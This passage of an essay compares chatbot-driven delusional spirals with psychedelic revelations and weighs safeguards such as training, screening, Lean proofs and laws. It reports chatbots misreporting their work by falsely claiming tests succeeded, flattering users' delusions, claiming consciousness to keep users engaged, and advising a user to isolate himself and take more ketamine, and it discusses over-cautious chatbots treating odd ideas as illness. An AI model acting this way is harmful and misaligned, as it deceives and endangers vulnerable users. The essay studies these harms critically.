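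Reports from people who developed strange convictions while using chatbots don't settle whether a feeling of insight was involved. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a review of 17 reported cases, led by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, in which a revelation about the nature of reality was one of three common themes. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards such convictions over days or weeks, and says the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Someone who drifts may have many small insights along the way, or may hear the same idea praised until it seems obvious, without any feeling of insight.

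There is better evidence that chatbots can weaken the checks on a bad idea. Brooks's friends and tests might have exposed his mistake, but some of the friends became convinced and ChatGPT falsely reported that tests had succeeded. Social isolation was also common in the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Their totals imply that about 31% of people writing about themselves mentioned it, compared with 84% of people writing about someone else. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about isolation, which may explain part of this gap.

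According to REBUS and FIBUS, psychedelics weaken the influence of a person's background knowledge, so the person becomes worse at rejecting bad ideas. A chatbot doesn't do this, but it can cut the person off from correction by others. This might be why a single sceptical answer from Gemini had such a large effect on Brooks.

Even so, Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often fails to dispel it, so an encouraging reply may not leave a user more deluded than a critical one would have.

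### How researchers could test this

A simple first test could be to repeat Batista and Griffiths's experiment, in which people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. After each round, researchers could ask participants whether the new sequence gave them an aha moment. If chatbots persuade people through feelings of insight, an agreeable chatbot should produce more of these moments, and confidence should rise most in the rounds that contain one. If confidence rises just as much in the other rounds, selected evidence is probably enough to explain the increase.

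This would not tell us much about revelations. To study those, researchers would need to follow heavy chatbot users for several months. After some of their longer conversations, participants could report what they had realised, how sure they were, and whether it felt like direct knowledge of how things are. Experts who had not seen these ratings could then judge the claims that can be checked. Before the study, researchers would need to validate the existing questionnaire on mystical experience with chatbot users.

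Evidence that a feeling of revelation regularly comes before a jump in confidence would support the comparison with psychedelics. If people became confident first, the feeling might just be what confidence feels like. Researchers could also randomly assign participants to chatbots that gave the same information with or without praise, and see whether praise produced more feelings of insight. They would need to exclude people at high risk of psychosis and stop the experiment for anyone who became unwell.

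### Feelings and reasons

If these studies found that chatbot users rarely have aha moments, chatbots could still make people certain of false things, because selected facts and invented test results can persuade people without a feeling of insight. But that conviction would differ from the kind a drug produces.

Both commuters, Anna and Ben, were sure their train would run, but Anna had checked the departure board and Ben had only a strong feeling. Someone who takes psilocybin and becomes sure that all is mind resembles Ben, because they have no relevant evidence. A chatbot user can be more like Anna on the day her train didn't come. It is reasonable to become more confident when a usually reliable adviser reports that a test worked, so someone with no grounds to suspect the adviser may end up with a false belief that they had good reason to hold.

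Brooks was somewhere in between. He had some reason to trust ChatGPT, but he knew that he had little training in mathematics, that experts were not replying, and that chatbots sometimes make things up. He was therefore much too confident, though he had more to go on than just a feeling that he could break encryption.

A belief that rests on false evidence should be easier to correct, because someone can show that the evidence is false. Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini contradicted it. William James also rejected his nitrous oxide revelation, but two decades later he still felt some of its authority. Two cases are too few to test the claim, and Brooks might still feel drawn to his theory at times too.

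### Time, cost and company

A psilocybin trip wears off by itself within hours, and the person then has days and weeks to think about it sober, as James did. A chatbot user can close the app at any moment, but can also reopen it at any hour and get more arguments for the idea. Chatbot use therefore has no automatic equivalent of sobering up, although sleep or a week without a phone might come close. Among the reports collected by Morrin and colleagues that gave a duration, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months. A chatbot conversation does have the advantage of leaving a transcript that a sceptical friend can read.

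The beliefs also seem to differ somewhat in how easy they are to test. Many psychedelic revelations concern the ultimate nature of reality, which no experiment can settle. Chatbots sometimes make specific promises that can be checked. CBS News describes a user named Small waiting at a beach for a woman whom ChatGPT had promised would come. But the most common delusion in the 185 reports was that the AI was conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

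The reported effects on people's lives also look very different. People who moved away from physicalism after a psychedelic ceremony tended to report greater well-being, whereas a third of the 185 chatbot reports mentioned the breakdown of a relationship and 17% mentioned a lost job. However, the ceremony study recruited people who had chosen to attend, presumably because they expected something good, and the chatbot reports came through a form for people who wanted to report harm. If researchers had asked for people harmed by psychedelics and people delighted by their chatbots, they might have found the opposite, so we can't conclude from these studies that beliefs from chatbots are more harmful than beliefs from drugs.

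Another difference is company, though this depends more on the setting than on the drug. Spirals are mostly solitary, whereas in the ceremony study, people's beliefs shifted more if they had felt emotionally in tune with the group. But few participants in the 2024 psilocybin study took the drug in a ceremony, and modern therapists try to avoid telling patients what their visions mean. Asterisk's *Tripping Alone* argues that something is lost when guides withhold interpretation, because many cultures have paired psychedelics with shared ways of making sense of them. A chatbot constantly offers interpretations, but unlike a community, it has no settled tradition that limits what it will endorse, so it can support one user's new religion and another's claim to have overturned physics.

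Finally, psychedelics change what people see and hear, whereas the reported chatbot cases rarely involve hallucinations. Someone who sees the walls move has a strong hint that something unusual is happening to their mind. Chatbot users usually get no such hint, because reading a false reply feels the same as reading a true one.

### Belief that the chatbot is conscious

The closest parallel may be in how readily people see minds in other things. After taking psilocybin, people were a little more inclined to think that insects, plants and the universe are conscious. Talking to a chatbot may similarly make people more inclined to think that AI is conscious.

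The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that accompanied warm, personal replies, then added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the coldest were formal and avoided any relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

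At the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions rated AI 11.0 points higher, out of 100, on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious. The researchers measured the latter with questions about feelings, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought AI is not truly conscious.

In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the warmer versions did not significantly change whether they thought AI really is conscious (0.9 points). This suggests that the belief develops only with repeated contact, unlike the changes people report after a single psychedelic session. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and the single-conversation group completed the final survey a month later, by which time a small effect could have faded.

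The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones and had no group without a chatbot. The gap of 4.9 points could mean that warm chatbots made people more inclined to believe in AI consciousness, that cold ones made them less inclined, or both. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly on the warm side of neutral, so the effect of an ordinary chatbot could well be smaller. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group without AI, alongside people who chatted with the companion app Replika. Researchers could use that design and ask both groups, before and after the trial, whether AI is conscious.

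The effect is similar in size to what psilocybin users reported. Their ratings, converted to a 100-point scale, rose by about nine points for belief in insect consciousness and about five for plant consciousness. The comparison is rough because these were changes over time in people who had all taken the drug.

The cause may well be different, because chatbots sometimes claim to have feelings, whereas mushrooms can't tell anyone that insects do. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and asked the simulated user to "stay with me", whereas the graders noted that GPT-5 avoided such claims. Users can also encourage these claims. One person in the logs studied by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. The chatbot eventually said, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

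People who come to believe in AI consciousness this way may simply be taking the chatbot's word for it. Or, as *Noosemia* (2025) theorizes, they may attribute a mind to the chatbot out of surprise when it seems to have grasped what they were thinking, which would be closer to an aha moment. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by also asking chatbot users whether insects and plants have minds. If a month of conversation made people more inclined to see minds in those too, the resemblance to psilocybin would be much stronger. If only their view of AI changed, the chatbot's own claims would be the simpler explanation.

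Belief in AI consciousness may also be less dominant in the reported delusions than it looks. Relatives and friends who filled in the form for Morrin and colleagues' dataset were asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person". The form had no such question about scientific discoveries, so people may have left those out.

### Aha moments in psychosis

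People can have a flood of insights without a drug or a chatbot. The philosopher Rob Sips had a stream of aha moments as he became psychotic, and his worldview collapsed under them. He published his account before ChatGPT existed, and Laukkonen and colleagues, who retell it, do not mention drugs.

*Psychiatric poetics* explains that Sips saw psychosis as alternating between aha and "anti-aha" experiences. In an aha experience, connections suddenly appear and everything seems to fit. This can easily turn into an anti-aha experience, in which everything loses its meaning, including what had just seemed certain. Sips and others later found similar experiences in interviews with people who had been psychotic.

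The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers described a "delusional mood" in which ordinary things seem significant and the person can't say why. *Meaningfulness and attachment*, which compares psychosis with dreams and psychedelic states, presents delusion as a way of making sense of this mood. Someone who feels that every passing car matters may eventually conclude that the drivers are following them. The feeling of significance comes before the explanation, as it does with a psychedelic.

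Sips's account supports the view that feelings of insight can change beliefs far more than they did in the anagram experiments. But it is a single account from memory, and his illness may have caused both the insights and the collapse of his worldview. His experience was also closer to a psychedelic experience than to Brooks's. Sips had more insights than he could fit into any one view of the world, while Brooks spent three weeks building a single, sprawling theory.

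Some psychotic convictions are also much harder to argue with. *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* quotes a patient of the French psychiatrist Esquirol who told him, "You are right, but you cannot convince me". It argues that such certainty comes from an experience that feels like revelation and leaves no room for doubt, so it does not depend on reasons that someone could refute. Brooks, by contrast, repeatedly asked for reasons. Ms. A might be a better match for Esquirol's patient. Her belief that she was in contact with her dead brother went away with treatment in hospital.

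This makes it harder to test whether chatbots cause insights, because a person in the early stages of psychosis may have a rush of aha moments and tell a chatbot about every one. The months-long study of chatbot users would therefore have to check whether the insights started before the long conversations did.

### Chatbots as companions on psychedelic trips

Some people who take psychedelics now use a chatbot as a trip sitter, a role normally filled by a sober person who stays with them to keep them calm and safe. One reason is the price of professional sessions. An MIT Technology Review investigation, summarised in Al-Sibai's *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs*, found that a single session with a licensed practitioner in Oregon costs between $1,500 and $3,200. Besides ordinary ChatGPT, people use specialised chatbots such as TripSitAI and The Shaman.

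A man named Peter took eight grams of psilocybin mushrooms, a very large dose, after a difficult period in 2023. ChatGPT made him a calming playlist and reassured him. As the trip deepened, he imagined himself as an all-seeing "higher consciousness beast" covered in eyes, and he found the experience transformative. 6AM Group's *People Are Using AI Chatbots to Guide Their Psychedelic Trips*, which reproduces a WIRED report, describes a 36-year-old first responder from Atlanta who had recently stopped drinking after 15 years of alcoholism. He took 700 micrograms of LSD, about seven times a typical recreational dose, and used an AI journaling app called Alterd as his trip sitter.

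A chatbot can also influence a person's drug use. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from their body and surroundings. According to Al-Sibai, ChatGPT also told him he would not fall from a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly.

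There are good theoretical reasons to worry about people using chatbots while on psychedelics. In the anagram experiments, an aha moment made a claim more believable only when it happened at the same time as the claim appeared. A person who is tripping may have many such moments, and a chatbot that keeps producing text will often have a sentence on the screen when one happens. If psychedelics also make people more suggestible, as one very small experiment indicates, flattery that would seem silly the next day might feel like a revelation. A psychotherapist quoted in GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips* said that good psychedelic therapy involves as little talking as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what a chatbot does.

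A chatbot might also help someone who is frightened and alone by reminding them that the drug will wear off, or by telling them to call an ambulance. We don't know which effect is more common. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of AI in addiction care, found no studies evaluating chatbots as dedicated tools for reducing the harm from drug use. Published stories are poor evidence because people who had a transformative night with ChatGPT are more likely to tell a reporter about it than people who ended up in hospital.

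## Which safeguards does the evidence support?

In clinical trials of psilocybin, trained staff ask participants about their psychiatric history, explain the risks, stay with them throughout, and help them make sense of the experience afterwards. People who talk to a chatbot all night usually have none of these safeguards. Some could carry over to chatbots, and companies have added others. Researchers have mostly tested whether such safeguards improve the chatbot's replies, which is easier than finding out whether fewer people end up with false beliefs.

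### Screening for psychosis risk

Psychedelic trials usually exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis or bipolar disorder, as Matthew Johnson, William Richards and Roland Griffiths recommended in their 2008 safety guidelines. They cited a 1960 survey by the psychiatrist Sidney Cohen, which covered about 1,200 volunteers, not patients, who had taken LSD or mescaline in experiments. Only one had a psychotic reaction lasting more than 48 hours, and screening for family history would have excluded that person, whose identical twin had schizophrenia. But researchers also prepare and supervise participants, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety of modern trials comes from screening.

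Anyone can open a chatbot without answering questions about past psychosis or family history. If companies did ask about past psychosis, they would still miss many people at risk, since 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode. Asking about relatives would identify some of them. But roughly nine in ten people with a parent or sibling who has schizophrenia never develop it, so excluding everyone with such a relative would mostly turn away people who would have been fine.

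Doctors are better placed to ask about chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that when someone develops psychosis or mania, clinicians should take a "technological history" by asking which chatbots the person uses, whether they use them at night, whether they have named the chatbot, and how they react to going without it. Hudon and Stip propose similar questions for anyone already known to be vulnerable in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (2025). Their warning signs include secrecy, lost sleep and a feeling of special communication with the chatbot.

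These are proposals, and neither team tested whether asking improves anyone's health. But asking takes only a few minutes, and a doctor who learns that a patient is up all night with a chatbot can at least treat the lack of sleep.

### Warning people that their worldview may change

Patients usually hear about a drug's physical and psychological risks before they agree to take it. Matvey and Kelley (2022), in *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy*, argue that patients should also hear that the drug might change what they believe about reality. Consent is difficult here because patients may end up happy with beliefs that might have appalled them before. Someone who would hate to become religious can only weigh that possibility if they know about it beforehand.

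Matvey and Kelley also recommend teaching patients epistemic humility, which they define as accepting that nobody can be sure of any view about the ultimate nature of reality. A patient could then hold a new belief somewhat lightly. Matvey and Kelley warn against infantilising patients, who can weigh up such a change in belief for themselves, as people do before other life-changing treatments such as weight-loss surgery.

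A warning could also lead people to adopt the belief it describes, especially if psychedelics make them suggestible. In *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, Cheung and Yaden (2024) raise a similar worry about therapists who offer patients a list of metaphysical positions to choose from after a session. They point out that changes in belief are often small, and that dwelling on them might make them larger. A clinician could reduce this risk by saying that some people's beliefs change but most people's change little, without describing the beliefs in detail.

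There is no direct evidence that such warnings prevent unearned conviction. The most encouraging result comes from the 1975 experiments, in which explaining belief perseverance to students largely removed it. However, the students heard the explanation after they had formed their beliefs, and they had little at stake.

Chatbot companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes, but this is much vaguer than telling them that a chatbot may agree with a bad idea for weeks and that they may become certain of it. Even a precise warning would not protect everyone, since some fully informed users still spiralled in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The advice also came too late for Allan Brooks. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks told OpenAI about the harm he had suffered, one of the replies explained why the company encourages users to "approach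 ChatGPT critically".

### Neither confirming nor dismissing a revelation

Timmermann, Watts and Dupuis (2022), in *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship*, recommend that therapists treat revelations with a "gentle touch", helping the patient explore what an experience means without ruling on whether it is true. They describe a man who took 25 mg of psilocybin in a depression trial. He fought a cruel creature that he thought was one of his parents, then felt he was a baby being smothered with a pillow by his mother.

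Two months later, his depression was in remission and the scene did not trouble him much. After six months, the depression had returned and he was preoccupied with whether his mother had really tried to suffocate him. He said the scene had felt "more real than the here and now", and he was inclined to think that something severe had happened. The research team referred him for ten sessions with a specialist therapist. He came to see whether it had happened as "not the point at all", and began asking what the message meant for him.

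For patients who are stuck in this way, Timmermann and colleagues describe a method with three stages:

1. The patient sets aside the question of truth, returns to the scene in imagination, and lets the emotion grow.
2. The patient considers what the scene shows about what they need or value. They might write a letter to the parent, but not send it, because nobody has established that the parent did anything wrong.
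3. A patient who still wants to know the truth can ask someone who was there at the time. If that is impossible, they listen to two pieces of music, imagining during the first that the event happened and during the second that it was only symbolic. They then notice which felt truer.

The order of these stages is a weakness. In memory experiments, people who imagine a childhood event often become more confident that it happened, so the first stage could strengthen a false memory before anyone has looked for evidence. The music exercise relies on the kind of feeling that is in doubt. Timmermann and colleagues warn about false memories and say the exercise cannot show what happened, but a patient who comes out of it with a strong gut feeling may forget this. Looking for records or witnesses first would be safer, at least when the patient is well enough to cope with the answer.

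One man regaining some peace of mind is also weak evidence for the approach, because he might have felt better after ten sessions with any good therapist.

Neutrality makes more sense for beliefs that nobody can check. Cheung and Yaden cite the World Psychiatric Association's position that psychiatrists should not use their role to promote spiritual or secular worldviews. If a patient says that the universe is conscious, the therapist can ask how the experience matters to the patient's life without taking a position on whether the claim is true.

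A chatbot could respond to that patient in the same way, but it should not be neutral about claims that are plainly false. OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to answer someone who believes that passing planes are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the person's fear seriously, states that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people they could talk to. If ChatGPT had stayed neutral about Brooks's formula, he might have kept phoning government agencies.

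### Waiting, and talking to other people

Psychedelic guides commonly advise people not to quit a job or end a marriage soon after a session. The evidence for waiting is indirect. The ten-second delay in the anagram experiments came before people saw the claim, so it doesn't show that beliefs fade after they form. The professional writers' aha ideas lost much of their appeal over six months, but the man who felt he had been smothered was more troubled after six months than after two.

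Waiting still does little harm when a decision isn't urgent. A chatbot user also has to stop discussing the idea with the chatbot in the meantime, or they may get more encouragement. This is hard for someone like Brooks, who believed that the world's payment systems were in danger and that every day of delay mattered.

Integration after a psychedelic session often involves other people, such as a therapist or a group, who can notice mistakes but can also introduce new ones. Timmermann and colleagues describe two-week ayahuasca retreats at Takiwasi, a centre in the Peruvian Amazon whose teachings combine shamanism, psychotherapy and Catholicism. In group discussions after the first ceremonies, staff and fellow visitors often suggest that someone's anxiety or strange visions reveal a demon. Visitors commonly report seeing demons in later ceremonies, and some go home having converted or returned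 to Catholicism.

Timmermann and colleagues think that blaming a demon may help some people, because it turns vague distress into something they can fight. But they doubt that visitors fully consent to the conversion, which they largely don't notice. So company protects people best when it includes some people outside the group that shares the belief. Brooks needed a sceptical friend who knew some mathematics and hadn't been drawn in by a job offer from ChatGPT.

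The nearest chatbot counterpart to integration is a feature OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can nominate one other adult, who has to accept. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff aim to review the case within an hour and may then send the contact a short message asking them to check in. The message doesn't include what the user wrote.

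The announcement gives no results. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have alerted anyone to Brooks's spiral. OpenAI could extend it to apparent mania or psychosis, but mistakes would be harmful. For example, it might warn a novelist's sister that the novelist seems psychotic when she is only drafting a paranoid character.

### Training chatbots not to endorse delusions

In 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion (Landymore, *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*). That October, it released an updated GPT-5, which it had trained with help from more than 170 clinicians. One aim of the training was for the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. OpenAI reported three results for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms.

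| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% |
| Estimate from recent real conversations | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer unacceptable replies |
| Ratings by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% fewer unacceptable replies |

The first result shows the largest improvement, with unacceptable replies falling from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. It probably also overstates the improvement the most, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and a new model would tend to score better on those even if it were no better overall. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they agreed with one another about a reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

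Independent researchers have found a large improvement too. For *DelusionEval*, a team based mainly at Stanford took real conversations from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, cut the conversations off after a user's message, and had current language models write the next reply. Another model then judged whether each reply contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief.

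| Who wrote the reply | Replies with delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| The original chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong. This selection also explains why GPT-4o did so much better the second time, so the fairest measure of OpenAI's progress is the fall from 50.3% to 15.6%, about two-thirds. But progress was uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship with the user about twice as often as its small Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

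A low score for delusional behaviour does not make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, scored about 13%, yet it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the cases where it should have, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. *DelusionEval* cautions against treating a good result as proof of clinical safety. Its tests also left out the memory features that real products use, which could make the products worse than these scores suggest.

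404 Media reports another test, in which the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest and Grok and Gemini the least safe. Since August 2025, Anthropic has told Claude, in standing instructions that it publishes, to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of users who show signs of mania or psychosis, and to share its concerns openly without being condescending. The tests cannot separate the effect of these instructions on Claude's performance from the effect of its training.

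Randomised experiments on conspiracy beliefs and sycophancy suggest that better replies should help users. But the participants in those experiments were not in a delusional spiral, and nobody has shown that the changes to ChatGPT made delusions rarer.

Adler suggests the narrower fix of training and testing chatbots to be honest about what they can do. A company can test for false claims like the ones ChatGPT made to Brooks without having to decide whether any user is deluded.

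### Detecting a spiral and interrupting it

Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* reports that Moore and colleagues propose that companies add filters to detect harmful conversations, though they accept that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. Some of this technology already exists, since Adler found that OpenAI's own tools could flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software that detects excessive agreement by the chatbot has an advantage over software that detects illness in the user, because it can correct the chatbot without diagnosing anyone.

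According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations that show acute distress to models that reason at length before answering. The company says these models apply its safety rules more consistently. *DelusionEval* gives this claim only weak support. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points when it reasoned more, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

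In May 2026, OpenAI described a system that also looks for signs of danger across separate conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't cover someone who calmly believes they have overturned physics.

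ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI has not reported whether people take them or benefit from them. A reminder every three hours would have reached Brooks about 100 times in his 300 hours of conversation, but he already had plenty of moments of doubt and lacked a good answer when they came.

### Shorter conversations and second opinions

The evidence for starting a new conversation is better. *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4's replies got worse when it was given more of the earlier conversation. With 100 extra messages, delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points, even after accounting for how much of this behaviour the earlier replies contained. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

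The test that 404 Media describes found the opposite for the safer models, which became more cautious as a conversation went on. The effect may depend on what the conversation contains. A good model could become more cautious after a long record of obvious symptoms, but it could also start praising the user if the record is full of praise from an earlier chatbot.

Companies could limit the length of conversations or how much a chatbot remembers. Au Yeung and colleagues list session limits among the measures that need testing, because they might also make chatbots less useful. A hard limit would annoy someone halfway through a long translation, and a user whose beliefs are spiraling could paste the old conversation into a new one.

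Users can get most of the benefit without any limit by turning off memory, opening a new chat, and describing the idea briefly without saying how they feel about it. They could also present it as someone else's theory and ask for the most serious mistake in it. Asking a different company's model led Brooks to give up his belief, though perhaps only because he didn't paste in the whole conversation. A second chatbot's answer is only another opinion, and different models may share errors because their developers train them on much of the same text.

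### Official letters and laws

In December 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the lawyers of 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter, which Au Yeung and colleagues quote, called "sycophantic and delusional" AI "a danger to the public, including children" and demanded stronger safeguards. *DelusionEval* reports that 42 states made the demand. The letter is not legally binding, but attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so the companies had reason to take it seriously. They also face lawsuits. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reports that a California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

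New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, the chatbot must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that Illinois has banned the use of chatbots as therapists.

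These laws would have done little for Brooks, who was an adult, was not suicidal or looking for therapy, and knew that he was talking to a machine. It is also debatable whether a law about companion chatbots covers a general assistant used to discuss mathematics.

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators adapt the systems they use to collect reports of side effects from medicines, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme. This could reveal that a new model was causing more harm than the last one, but it wouldn't prevent the first cases.

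### Checks that do not depend on the chatbot

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so a chatbot's help is no longer reason enough to dismiss an amateur's claimed breakthrough. Most such claims are still wrong. The real breakthroughs are those that pass a test whose result doesn't depend on what the chatbot or its user thinks of the idea.

A chatbot's approval is a poor test of a theory because it is easy to get. Suppose a chatbot praises 95% of correct theories and 90% of wrong ones. Its praise multiplies the odds that a theory is right by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. If the man with no training in physics had a theory of gravity with a one in a thousand chance of being right, the chance would be about the same after the praise. Asking again in the same conversation would add almost no evidence.

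For mathematics, the strictest test is a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the basic axioms and from results it has already checked. The outcome doesn't depend on whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, or on how confident either sounds.

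People can still fool themselves with Lean in several ways:

- A chatbot may claim that Lean accepted a proof when it never ran the program. The user should run Lean on their own computer, or ask someone else to.
- The proof may have a gap. In Lean, writing the word "sorry" in place of a step lets the program continue with only a warning. A proof can also include an extra axiom that assumes what it was supposed to show.
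- The statement may not mean what the user thinks. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts, the proof is trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it.

A computer can settle the first two problems, but someone who knows the field has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, so an expert is more likely to agree to do it. An idea too vague to write down as a precise statement, as Brooks's may have been, cannot yet be proved.

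Brooks could also have tested his claim about encryption without a proof. One widely used encryption method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those two factors from 8,633 takes some searching. If the product had about 600 digits, no publicly known method could find its factors on an ordinary computer within a lifetime. A friend could have used standard software to pick two 300-digit primes, multiplied them, and given Brooks only the product. If his formula worked, he could have returned the two primes, and the friend could have checked them in a second. ChatGPT could not have faked this result, because only the friend would have had the primes.

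Theories about the physical world need a prediction that could fail. Suppose the man with the theory of gravity predicts the result of a measurement that nobody has made yet, and the prediction has only one chance in a thousand of coming true if his theory is wrong. If it comes true, the chance that he is right rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. A second, independent success like this would raise it to about 99.9%. For this to work, he has to write the prediction down in advance, agree on what would count as failure, and let someone else take the measurement. Otherwise he or the chatbot can explain away a miss.

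These tests can be used without deciding whether the person is ill, and they apply equally to a genius and a crank. But the person has to be willing to take them and accept the result. Brooks probably would have been willing, since he kept asking for proof. Esquirol's patient, who agreed that the doctor was right but remained unconvinced, would not have accepted the result.

No such test exists for the belief that the universe is conscious. A person who comes to believe it after a psilocybin session can at least ask what evidence they have now that they lacked the day before. If they have only the feeling, they have little reason to be much surer than they were. They also have good reason not to risk their savings or their health on the belief.

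### Could cautious chatbots do harm?

Some people worry that safer chatbots will treat unusual ideas as symptoms. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to distress, but a widow who feels her late husband's presence or someone who prays for a miracle might fit that description. Novelists write paranoid narrators, and scientists sometimes propose theories that sound mad but turn out to be right. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that alarm about AI psychosis could lead people to label ordinary experiences as illness, and Hudon and Stip caution clinicians against treating normal attachment to technology that way.

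The worry is reasonable. Clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's replies in difficult cases, so companies often have no agreed right answer to train towards. Most users who say something strange are well, so even an accurate detector will flag many of them by mistake. *DelusionEval* uses only conversations that went wrong, so a chatbot could do well on it by treating every odd remark as a delusion, even though this would make it very frustrating for everyone else.

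A chatbot can question an idea without questioning the person's sanity. If someone announces a new law of physics, the chatbot can ask what the law predicts that existing physics does not, which is useful whether the user is a physicist, a hobbyist or in the early stages of mania. With religious beliefs, the chatbot can follow the psychiatrists' rule and promote neither faith nor disbelief, unless the belief is about to lead to harm, as when someone refuses insulin because they believe God will provide.

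Safeguards are harder to apply to fiction, because a user can present a delusion as a story. Ms. A encouraged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" while she was trying to reach her dead brother. A chatbot could write the story and still answer plainly when the user asks whether it is true. It could also stop writing if the user starts acting on the plot.

A little evidence suggests that caution need not make ordinary use worse. When OpenAI tested its notes about earlier warning signs, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. But this was the company's own test of a system aimed at suicide and violence, and average preferences could easily miss a few religious or eccentric users whom the chatbot had offended. Researchers could test for this more directly by giving chatbots a mix of delusions, novels, prayers and sound but surprising theories,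 then counting how often they miss a delusion and how often they mistake something else for one.

### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they prevent or correct unearned conviction. The ranking is a judgement, because the studies measured very different things.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | A valid Lean proof or a risky prediction can largely settle a claim by itself | Works only for claims that someone can check, and only if the person accepts the result |
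| Training chatbots to disagree | Large improvements in company and independent tests; randomised experiments on healthy people's beliefs | No evidence yet that delusions have become rarer |
| Starting afresh or asking another model | Replies got worse with longer histories in one test; Brooks's case | Another test found the reverse for safer models |
| Screening | Few lasting psychotic reactions among screened volunteers in psychedelic research | Would miss most first episodes among chatbot users |
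| Integration with other people | Case reports | A group can also instil false beliefs |
| Detecting spirals | Better replies about self-harm and violence | No published results for delusions |
| Consent and warnings | The 1975 experiments on belief perseverance | Fully informed users still spiralled in simulations |
| Waiting before acting | Writers' aha ideas lost appeal over six months | Some convictions grow stronger with time |
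| A neutral facilitator | One detailed case | No comparison group, and a possible risk of false memories |
| Break reminders | None | Easy to ignore |

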